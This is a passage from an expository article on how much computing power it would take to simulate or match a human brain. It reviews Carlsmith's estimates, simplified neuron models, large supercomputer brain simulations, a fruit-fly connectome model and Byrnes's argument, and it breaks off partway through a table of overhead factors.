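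*Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) proposes a network that generates a range of possible responses to an input, because a real neuron's response varies. If an experimenter gives the same cell the same input twice, the number and timing of the spikes usually differ, so a model that matched one recording to the millisecond would match it more closely than the cell's own repeat trials do. Near a tipping point, the cell may fire a burst on one trial and stay silent on the next. A substitute trained to minimise its average error then predicts a compromise between the two, which the real cell never produces.

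*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tested whether a network with a fixed number of parameters does better with more neurons or more complicated ones. The networks were built from ELM neurons and learned to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. Those with very simple neurons and those with very few neurons both did badly. The best network had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, or 1,024 neurons with 25 each when the parameter budget was four times larger. Neurons of intermediate complexity also did best when the budget was FLOP or running time. Some of a real neuron's complexity may therefore be useful for the tasks a brain performs. If so, replacing neurons with very simple units would take more units than there were neurons.

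### Does a model need more than the signals?

All these substitutes ignore most of what happens inside the cell. Carlsmith sets out an argument that this is acceptable, and credits the idea to Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published Carlsmith's report, and who now runs the AI company Anthropic. It goes like this:

1. A process inside a neuron can affect how well the brain does a task only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells.
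2. A model that receives the same signals and sends the same ones in return therefore plays the same part in the task, whatever it leaves out.
3. If we replace every cell involved with such a model, the whole should perform the task as well as the brain does.

Besides firing spikes, neurons signal by releasing chemicals that act over a wide area, and some signal through direct electrical connections. Programmers rely on the same reasoning when they replace a module of a chip with code.

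The argument limits what a model has to reproduce, but it doesn't show that reproducing it takes little computation. Carlsmith's counterexample is factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits. That is far fewer bits than a neuron receives each second, yet finding the number's two prime factors took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. He also gives a reason, again from Amodei, to expect that neurons need less computation than that. Many dendritic effects amount to summing a group of inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and because the dendrites form a tree, there can't be more such groups than inputs.

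Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting one operation per addition and ten per nonlinear function. A point neuron then takes 1,010 operations. Ten dendritic groups of 100 inputs raise this to 1,120, and one group per input would raise it only about elevenfold. Dendritic models compare less favourably with an event-driven point neuron. If each of the 1,000 inputs fires once per second, that neuron does about one addition per millisecond, and recomputing 100 dendritic groups every millisecond would take hundreds of times as many operations.

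In a few cases, researchers know what a neuron's signals are for, and computing the same result directly takes very few operations. Locusts, for example, have a neuron that helps them escape approaching objects. According to Carlsmith, researchers think its dendrites and cell body physically carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do in a few dozen operations.

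### What the substitutes may be missing

Nobody can yet record the full pattern of inputs that a neuron receives in a living brain. Beniaguev and colleagues used random inputs spread evenly over the dendrites, but some dendritic effects appear mainly when neighbouring synapses are active together, and there is evidence that real inputs sometimes cluster in this way. A substitute that does well on random inputs could therefore do badly on real ones.

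The retina is an exception, because experimenters can control the light that reaches it and record what it sends to the brain. Carlsmith cites a talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister in which a simple model's predictions had an 80% correlation with retinal cells' responses to a film, while the cells' own responses to repeated showings correlated at 85 to 90%. Cells deeper in the brain may be harder to predict. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus also pointed out to Carlsmith that such measures don't account for what a signal means, so a model could score well and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

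Beniaguev and colleagues and Spieler and colleagues imitated Hay's equations, which may also describe a living cell inaccurately. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, doesn't think it's obvious that models of this kind capture everything a neuron does, because they simplify too. If Hay's equations leave out something important, Branch-ELM's 5,329 parameters are too few. There could also be more parameters than needed, since some of the behaviour that Branch-ELM reproduces may make no difference to any task.

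Simulating learning takes further computation. All the substitutes have fixed parameters once training ends, but a living neuron's synapses change with experience, through chemical processes that none of these models track. Carlsmith estimates the computation for learning separately. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao* (2019) records the Stanford philosopher's view that such biochemical processes are "free" for the brain, because they simply happen, but can take a lot of computation to simulate. Cao adds that a model containing only the processes that matter for a set of tasks might need little computation. Nobody has a reliable way to identify those processes.

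Eric Jonas, who tested neuroscience methods on the 6502 with Kording, is more doubtful. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas* (2019), he says that even with a billion transistors he wouldn't know how to create a reasonable simulation of a neuron. He points to spikes within the dendrites, elaborate chemistry at the synapses, and many types of channel that the cell modifies and moves around. He also isn't convinced by any argument that limits how much information a neuron can store. If neurons store some of it in molecules such as DNA, estimates of the brain's compute would change by several orders of magnitude.

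Jonas guessed that active dendrites might require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as adding up the inputs. The later work on the layer 5 cell falls within that range. An event-driven integrate-and-fire neuron receiving 16 spikes per millisecond needs about 20 operations, and an event-driven Branch-ELM needs about 250 times as many. Jonas also thought it reasonable to expect that simplified models of dendrites would be found, as they were for this cell.

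A billion transistors would be plenty for the simplified model. At the H100's ratio of arithmetic speed to transistors, they could do about 10^13 FLOP/s, enough for roughly a million Branch-ELM neurons if memory could supply the data fast enough. But Jonas was talking about real neurons, and he sympathises with the many physiologists who say we don't know what those neurons do.

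## Simulations of brain tissue and whole brains

Neuroscientists also connect model neurons into networks and run them on supercomputers. The largest networks have about 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. They can be this large because they use point neurons, which take only a few operations per time step to simulate. Networks of biophysically detailed neurons have to be much smaller, and one of the largest simulates the cortex of a mouse.

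### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It included almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the data on cell types and the connections between regions.

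Each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. According to the website of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, the neurons follow a "perisomatic" model. In such models, the voltage-controlled channels are usually near the cell body, and the dendrites conduct current passively. The simulation tracks voltages all over the cell, but it probably lacks much of the dendritic behaviour that made the layer 5 cell hard to imitate.

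Simulating one second of the cortex's activity took no more than 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the project, told GeekWire that models this detailed, even much smaller ones, commonly run thousands of times slower than real time.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the simulation, less than 2% of Fugaku's rated speed. At that speed, the simulation does about 2.3 × 10^17 operations in 32 seconds, or 26 million per neuron per simulated millisecond. This is close to the 18 million estimated for the layer 5 cell by counting its compartments and channels, even though the mouse neurons probably have fewer channels. If each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons took as much work, simulating the brain in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

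The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* shows the simulated cortex in a resting state, with neurons firing but no task to perform or particular input to process. The model has no plasticity, so its synapses never change with experience. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it also lacks neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond) and a detailed representation of sensory input. He thinks a monkey brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, but said that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

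### Networks with as many neurons as a human brain

The Digital Twin Brain, which Lu and colleagues developed in China, has 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs.

Lu and colleagues tuned the network to match the changes in blood oxygen that fMRI recorded in a person doing a visual task. They first fitted a network of 200 million neurons and used it to set the full network's starting values. Then they repeatedly adjusted the full network to bring its simulated signal closer to the recorded one. The final correlation between the two signals was 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input.

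In this experiment a person did the task, and the network reproduced the scans. The network did not have to look at a picture and give an answer. *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* also assesses a model by how closely it resembles brain images. The match is limited evidence that the model works like a brain, partly because Lu and colleagues fitted it to the scans and because each point in a scan averages the activity of a huge number of neurons. Many different patterns of spikes could produce the same average.

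A larger simulation followed in September 2026, when Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used MRI scans to set how many neurons each block has and how strongly the blocks connect. The program chooses the individual synapses at random within these limits and keeps them fixed throughout the run.

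The network produced firing patterns meant to resemble those of a healthy resting brain and a resting brain with epilepsy. Feng and colleagues plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch. In the epilepsy version, the excitatory neurons fire in irregular clusters. The network performed no task. Feng and colleagues report that the main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much biological time it simulated, so the slowdown is unknown.

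Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimated by extrapolation that JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses. Their largest actual run was on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Some press reports have described the JUPITER estimate as a simulation of the human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* says that researchers showed that a network matching the cortex's 20 billion neurons could run there.

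Golosio and colleagues tested whether larger networks would fit in memory by having four GPUs build their shares of a huge network, without building the rest, and measuring the memory used. This shows whether a network can be built but doesn't simulate its activity. The connections were also completely random, unlike those in a real cortex. Thomas Nowotny, a neuroscientist quoted by Futurism, points out that a simulation can be as large as a brain without simulating the brain.

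Much smaller machines can run networks with about 1% as many neurons as a human brain. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) describes a network of 860 million neurons and 860 billion connections run on 240 processor cores. Simulating a tenth of a second of its activity took 667 seconds. The network is a test of the software and has none of the brain's anatomy. The result doesn't show that adding computers would be enough to reach 86 billion neurons.

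### Smaller networks that match recordings

Other researchers simulate fewer neurons and compare their activity with recordings of individual spikes. One model covers 32 areas of the macaque cortex involved in vision, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre with a realistic density of neurons and synapses. Golosio and colleagues ran it on 32 GPUs at about 15 times slower than real time. The model has no visual input, and its activity resembles that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest.

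A similar model of the human cortex, from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, has 3.47 million neurons. According to *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2025), its activity didn't match experiments when connections had the same strength everywhere, but with stronger connections between areas it reproduced the statistics of spikes recorded in human frontal cortex. Bossard and colleagues report that a model of one human hemisphere from the same centre needed about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds, about 94 times slower than real time.

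The table also includes two earlier records, which *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes. Only the mouse cortex uses biophysically detailed neurons.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Host | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | about 10 trillion | 147,456 processors | about 643 for each spike per second |
| Random network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
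| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Human hemisphere | 3.47 million | 42.8 billion | 768 cores | about 94 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 32 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not stated |
| Synthetic network, 2026 | 860 million | 860 billion | 240 cores | about 6,700 |

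The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used about eight times as many nodes as CerebroSim did on LineShine, but simulated roughly a nine-thousandth as many neurons. Fugaku simulated about 60 neurons per node and LineShine about 4.7 million. The nodes are not equally powerful, but most of the difference comes from the neuron models.

### A fruit fly's brain on an ordinary computer

The fruit fly is the largest animal discussed here for which researchers have a nearly complete wiring diagram of the brain, or *connectome*. They built it from electron microscope images, and it is the closest equivalent in neuroscience to the 6502's netlist. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in 2024. The simulation has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to Bossard and colleagues.

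Every neuron in the model is the same simple integrate-and-fire unit. The number of synapses between two neurons in the connectome sets how strongly one affects the other, and each neuron's predicted chemical signal determines whether its effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues didn't train the network on any behaviour.

Shiu and colleagues then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar on the fly's mouthparts, and the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the mouthparts for feeding. The model also predicted which neurons along the way were needed, and they tested predictions by switching neurons on with light in living flies. When they instead activated touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae, the model identified a circuit that makes flies groom themselves.

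Running the fly model takes so little computation that a single laptop core could do it in real time. Izhikevich gives a figure of 5 operations per update for an integrate-and-fire neuron, so 100,000 neurons with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds need about 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Delivering spikes would add little, because 50 million synapses each carrying one spike per second need only 50 million additions per second.

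We therefore learn more about behaviour from the fly model than from the human-scale simulations, even though it uses a tiny fraction of the computation. The main reason is that Shiu and colleagues knew which neuron connects to which, and what many of the sensory and motor neurons do, whereas Feng and colleagues had to draw their synapses at random. The fly model also has serious gaps. Its neurons are silent until the user activates some of them, while many real neurons fire spontaneously, and it doesn't include learning or internal states such as hunger.

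It doesn't perform a task in the full sense either, since it has no body and nothing it does affects what it senses next. A few simulations of smaller nervous systems do. BAAIWorm, which Bossard and colleagues also describe, connects a biophysically detailed model of part of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a simulated body in a simulated environment. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a detailed model is feasible. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* reports that worm models of this kind now reproduce specific behaviours, while whole-brain fly models reproduce the known dynamics of certain circuits.

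### Estimates for a human brain at each level

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain in real time at different levels of description. Their roadmap, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published, gives these figures:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
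| Ion currents and voltages in compartments | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

As in the adder, a lower level has more parts and shorter time steps. The estimate grows by a factor of 10^28 from the top row to the bottom, although the brain does the same things in every row.

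The recent simulations give a rough check on two rows of the table. Scaling up the mouse cortex simulation gave 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a fifth of the estimate for ion currents. CerebroSim, a spiking network, ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If its slowdown was about 100, like the Digital Twin Brain's, a real-time version would need 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, close to the estimate of 10^18.

Carlsmith cites two more estimates. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, who ran the cat-scale simulation in the table, concluded in 2009 that simulating a human cortex in real time with point neurons would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to build detailed models of brain tissue, estimated that a simulation at the level of molecules would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. His figure is about 400 billion times larger because it is for a simulation that tracks molecules rather than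 whole neurons.

*Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* cites an estimate that the simulation Ananthanarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2009 would have drawn about 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. A human brain uses about 20 watts. The estimate applies to the conventional supercomputers of the time, and the same calculation for a modern GPU would give a much lower figure.

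### Counting time steps or counting spikes

Estimates can differ by a factor of thousands even when they describe the same network of point neurons. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If the program updates every synapse every millisecond, the total is

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × 1,000 updates per second = 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second

Most synapses carry a spike far less often than that. If the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, and the program does something only when a spike arrives, the total is

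(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second

The first method does 1,000 to 10,000 updates for each spike that arrives. Nearly all of these updates process a synapse where nothing is happening, much as a clock-driven simulation of the NES recomputes nodes that haven't changed.

A simulation can skip these updates without losing accuracy. After a spike arrives, the current through a simple synapse fades at a fixed rate, so the program can calculate what remains at any later time in one step. It can also keep one running total for each neuron, as an event-driven Branch-ELM would for each branch. But the shortcut fails if each synapse has a state that depends on another changing quantity. An NMDA receptor responds to the local voltage, for instance, and some models of learning adjust a synapse continuously.

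The simulation must still update the neurons themselves, which by Izhikevich's count takes about 10^15 FLOP/s for the simplest models. That equals the top of the range for processing spikes. Event-driven methods can reduce this computation too, but only if a program can calculate when a neuron will next fire without stepping through time.

The share of running time that depends on spikes varies with the program and the machine. Lu and colleagues ran the Digital Twin Brain at average firing rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second. If the fastest run was at 7 and the slowest at 30, each simulated second took about 49 seconds, plus 2.3 seconds for each spike per second. Raising the firing rate more than fourfold less than doubled the running time. At one spike per second, about 95% of the time would go to work that doesn't depend on spikes. By contrast, *Digital Twin Brain* gives the slowdown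 of the cat-scale simulation as 643 for each spike per second, which implies that its running time was roughly proportional to the number of spikes.

### Memory and communication

Neither way of counting predicts how long a brain simulation takes on a real machine, because the host usually spends little of its time on arithmetic. In the macaque simulation, updating 4.13 million neurons 10,000 times per second, with 5 operations per update, takes about 2 × 10^11 operations for each simulated second. Assuming a generous ten spikes per neuron per second, delivering the spikes takes another 2.4 × 10^11 additions. The 32 GPUs took 15 seconds to simulate one second. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per GPU, they could have done 4.8 × 10^16 operations in that time, about 100,000 times as many as the network needed.

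CerebroSim ran at about 1% of its host supercomputer's peak speed, partly because spikes are hard to send efficiently. Messages between the programs that share the simulation average only 357 bytes, while the network reaches full speed with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that sending the messages individually would use only about 4.4% of the network's capacity. A message may also have to reach thousands of other programs, because neurons have targets all over the brain.

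Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by combining messages going the same way. They also took advantage of the time spikes take to travel in a real brain. A spike has an average of 76 time steps to arrive, so the program can send it in advance while the processors do other work. This improved performance by 59 to 262% over standard communication methods.

Delivering a spike within one node is also slow, because the neuron's targets are scattered across memory and the processor has to fetch each one before adding a single number to it.

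Synapses also take up a lot of memory. The Digital Twin Brain's 14,012 GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which is less than 5 bytes per synapse to hold its target, strength and delay. Golosio and colleagues say this platform doesn't store individual synapses. CerebroSim doesn't either. Whenever a neuron fires, the program regenerates that neuron's synapses from the same random seed, as Izhikevich's program did. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original.

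This saving depends on the synapses being random and fixed. A program can't regenerate a connection that learning has changed or that researchers measured in a real brain unless it stores the difference. A simulation of a particular person's brain would therefore need far more memory than CerebroSim, even with the same number of neurons and synapses.

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* names memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors as the main hardware limits for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. A machine with a different design can therefore be much faster without doing more arithmetic. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a model of a small patch of cortex that ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips that keep their memory next to the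 processing units. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time.

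## What the cost of a brain simulation says about the compute required

It is easy to mistake the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the compute needed to match one. People who make this mistake reason that if a faithful simulation of the brain takes X FLOP/s, a machine needs X FLOP/s to match the brain. Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that some people conclude from this that human-level AI will never happen, because running it would take an impossibly large amount of computing and electricity.

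The word "needs" could mean any of these:

- **Enough.** A machine with X FLOP/s could match the brain if it had the right software.
- **Typical.** The machines that engineers eventually build to match the brain will use about X.
- **Minimum.** No machine with less than X could match the brain.

For the 32-bit adder, the sufficient, typical, and minimum numbers of operations are all known. The switch-level simulation takes about 580,000 operations, so 580,000 is enough to add two numbers. Programmers typically use the host's add instruction, which is one operation, and one is also the minimum. Someone who had only the simulation would know only that 580,000 is enough.

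Carlsmith explains the difference by comparing the brain to a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and you know of only one bridge like it. If that bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. If it is made of steel, you first have to work out how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel. The brain is more like the steel bridge, since it has no floating-point operations to count. Carlsmith adds that it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until you say what you want to know, and he thinks the same is true of the brain's FLOP/s.

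### What a working simulation would show

Carlsmith defines matching the brain by inputs and outputs. His example tasks include writing code within an hour to solve a complex software problem from a description, and reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week as well as an average reviewer would. He leaves out consciousness and the survival of a particular person's identity. Someone who wants to copy a particular mind may therefore need a simulation even if a program that needs much less compute could do all of that person's work.

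If a brain simulation did such tasks at human speed, its FLOP/s would certainly be enough. No simulation has done so yet, including those with as many neurons as a human brain. Their FLOP/s figures measure the compute needed to run a network of a certain size and detail. A network with the wrong connections could run at the same speed but be unable to read a sentence.

The figures could still be enough, but only if the simulation tracks everything that affects how well the brain does its tasks and someone finds the right connection strengths. Finding them may be much harder than running the simulation with them. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image and took about 10^19 to train.

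Adding detail to a simulation makes it more likely to track everything important, but it also increases the compute used. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s for the same brain doing the same tasks, so at most one of them could be the minimum required. If a simulation of spikes could perform every task using 10^18 FLOP/s, the tasks would not require the 10^25 FLOP/s needed to track small molecules. So although a very detailed simulation is the safest evidence that some amount of compute is enough, it is the weakest evidence that the tasks require that much.

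The brain's energy use also suggests that the highest compute estimates are far above what the brain needs. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Carlsmith cites Sandberg's calculation that a brain running on 20 watts can do at most about 10^22 irreversible operations (ones that erase information) per second. The molecular simulations would do thousands of times that many, or far more, mostly to work out where molecules go.

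In principle, a computer can avoid this limit by erasing almost no information. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records Christiano's view that this is possible but that the brain is very unlikely to do it. He would bet that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so Christiano is very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s is enough.

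Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, argues that the brain operates close to physical limits, but he still rejects inferring how much compute it uses from the compute needed to emulate it. Responding to an objection that he had done so, he denied it and said that closely emulating a brain could take arbitrarily more compute than the brain itself uses, depending on what "closely" means.

### Byrnes's pocket calculator

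Byrnes asks how much compute a typical AI would need to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He considers the point about three years after researchers learn how to build such an AI, when engineers have had time to improve it.

His argument starts from the laptop that can multiply two numbers either directly, in a few clock cycles, or by simulating the chip of a pocket calculator. By analogy, programmers who understood how the brain learns could write the same algorithm in a form that suits their chips, instead of simulating the neurons that run it. His estimate goes as follows:

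1. He starts with Carlsmith's count of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second.
2. He lowers the top of the range to 10^14. He thinks that the brain has nearer 10^14 synapses than 10^15, because many neurons have far fewer connections than the large cells of the cortex, and that the average neuron fires about 0.1 times per second.
3. He allows one FLOP for each arriving spike, the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100.
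4. He divides by something like 100 for the difference between running the algorithm sensibly and simulating neurons. He says that he gives this factor "without justification".
5. He makes further reductions because the brain spends effort on things like smell and didn't evolve to do science.

Steps 1 to 4 give between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. He thinks there is a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 would be enough.

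So he would reach 10^14 from steps 1 to 3 alone, and the hundredfold discount is a margin of safety in case those steps are too low, which they might be. Even with event-driven shortcuts, the most efficient substitute for the layer 5 cell needs about 5,000 FLOP per millisecond. If each of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex needed as much, the total would be 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Dividing by 100 leaves 8 × 10^14, or about ten RTX 4090s. This probably overstates the compute required, because layer 5 cells are unusually large, but it shows how much the estimate would depend on the discount if dendrites matter.

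In December 2025, Byrnes added the Super Nintendo as a second illustration. He contrasts a nearly perfect emulator that needed a 3 GHz computer with older ones that he says ran well at 25 MHz, a 120-fold gap. But the 25 MHz figure is for an NES emulator, and using ZSNES's 233 MHz instead reduces the gap to about 13-fold. Both programs imitate the console's instructions, so the comparison measures the extra compute needed for accuracy, not the compute that rewriting the game would save. The transistor-level simulations of the 6502 are closer to his calculator example, and their overhead factors are far above 100.

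Byrnes lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers fail to find some principle the brain uses to greatly reduce computation, and make up for it with bigger machines. They might also build something needlessly complicated, such as an overly detailed brain simulation. He gives this little weight because he expects that within three years somebody would work out which parts were necessary and discard the rest.

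He first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, but raised this to 100 gigabytes in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books almost word for word. The new figure is more than the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the gaming computer, though he says his odds still roughly reflect his beliefs.

Other guesses differ by much more. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI that matches humans, five years after the first such AI. The question set a lower standard than matching von Neumann. At the other extreme, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts it, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is probably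 too slow even to process a video feed.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and put most weight on a count of the brain's signals. His budget has three main parts:

| What the model must reproduce | Low (FLOP/s) | High (FLOP/s) | What the high figure allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10^15 spikes per second at 100 FLOP each |
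| Each neuron's "decision" to fire | 10^13 | 10^17 | A Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron |
| Learning | Below 10^13 | 10^17 | Another 100 FLOP for each arriving spike |

He rounds heavily and treats the total as 10^13 to 10^17 as well. He expects other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, because most are slower, less precise or less frequent than spikes. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, so if each needed as much compute as a neuron, they would less than double the total.

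Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the brain. He thinks that, given the right software, 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance a machine would need more than 10^21. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he says he finds the arguments that less compute is enough more convincing than the arguments that more is necessary. He also warns that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is required, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

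Carlsmith checked the count against programs that already do part of the brain's job. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching them takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so if it did nothing but classify images, scaling up would give only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also helps to predict movement, learn from experience and judge which objects a person can grasp, and the classifier makes mistakes that people don't. He therefore treats the comparison as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

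Scaling up networks that imitate the retina to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, whereas the roboticist Hans Moravec's older retina estimate scales to 10^12 to 10^15. Moravec counted the operations needed to detect edges and motion, which he thought the retina did, while the networks predict the firing of its cells. Some of the difference is computation the retina does that Moravec left out, but nobody knows how much.

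### Reasons to expect a higher number

Stephen Larson co-founded a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he advises using the worst case as the default while nobody knows how far neuron models can be simplified. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to leave something out of a model. Even temperature and acidity affect neurons, and he had tried without success to show that a model could ignore them. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify any particular number of FLOP/s.

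His caution is sensible for a modeller, who may not be able to tell why a simulation failed if it left out something important, but it is less useful for prediction. Carlsmith distinguishes between how to do neuroscience and how to bet now on what neuroscience will eventually find, and a worst case is rarely the best bet. Which error is worse also depends on the decision. Someone buying a supercomputer to run a brain simulation should worry more about an estimate that is too low. Byrnes is partly interested in whether governments could prevent dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters, and for that purpose an estimate that is too high is worse.

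According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Jonas, he thinks the estimates are worth attempting but expects error bars of something like ten orders of magnitude. He sees reasons for both higher and lower estimates. A single cell now seems to him capable of far more complex computation than it did 20 years earlier. But he also calls biology a mess that is probably far from maximally efficient, and thinks a piece of cortex might have several orders of magnitude more computing capacity than its task requires.

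His co-author on the 6502 study, Konrad Kording, reaches a similar spread of estimates by a different method in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*. He gets about 10^15 multiplications per second by counting spikes, and about 10^20 if each neuron is as complicated as a small network that trains itself. His low estimate starts from vision, which he thinks takes up about half the brain and which computers can largely do with modest hardware. If the other half is no harder, today's hardware could be enough. He puts the gap between the lowest and highest estimates at about ten orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold discount is a small correction by comparison.

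Christiano gives a reason to think that a machine can't match the brain with far less compute. The brain performs a huge variety of tasks, and the machine must do all of them. He expects that at least one of these tasks uses much of the brain's resources and that the brain's method for it is within a factor of 10 or 100 of the most efficient possible. He compares the brain to a 1960s computer. Many of that computer's programs, such as those that sorted lists, were already close to the best possible, so a modern machine couldn't do the same jobs with far fewer operations.

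If he is right, better algorithms can't save much on that hardest task. But that doesn't justify using the compute needed for a simulation as the estimate. The 1960s computer's sorting program may use nearly the fewest possible instructions, yet simulating the computer's transistors still takes thousands of times as many operations as running the program. Christiano himself says that any method for estimating the compute in a brain should give the right answer when applied to a V100, counting one FLOP for each FLOP the chip performs and not the operations needed to model every transistor.

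He also suggests estimating the brain's computing capacity without simulation, by comparing how much data the brain and a chip can move. He estimates that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 moves about 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If evolution and engineers struck a similar balance between communication and calculation, the brain's computing capacity may be comparable to the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s, or lower. However, that balance has changed a great deal over time in human-made computers.

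### Does a discount measured on chips apply to brains?

The overhead factors measured on machines vary too much to give a single number for the brain. The table applies four of them to 10^15 FLOP/s, which assumes one FLOP per arriving spike and the high end of Carlsmith's estimate of how many spikes arrive per second.

| Overhead factor | Where it comes from | What would remain of 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
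| 1 | An ideal grid of resistors that multiplies | 10^15 |
| 100 | Byrnes's guess for the brain | 10^13 |
| 14,800 | Counting the H100's switches instead of its arithmetic | 7 × 10^10 |
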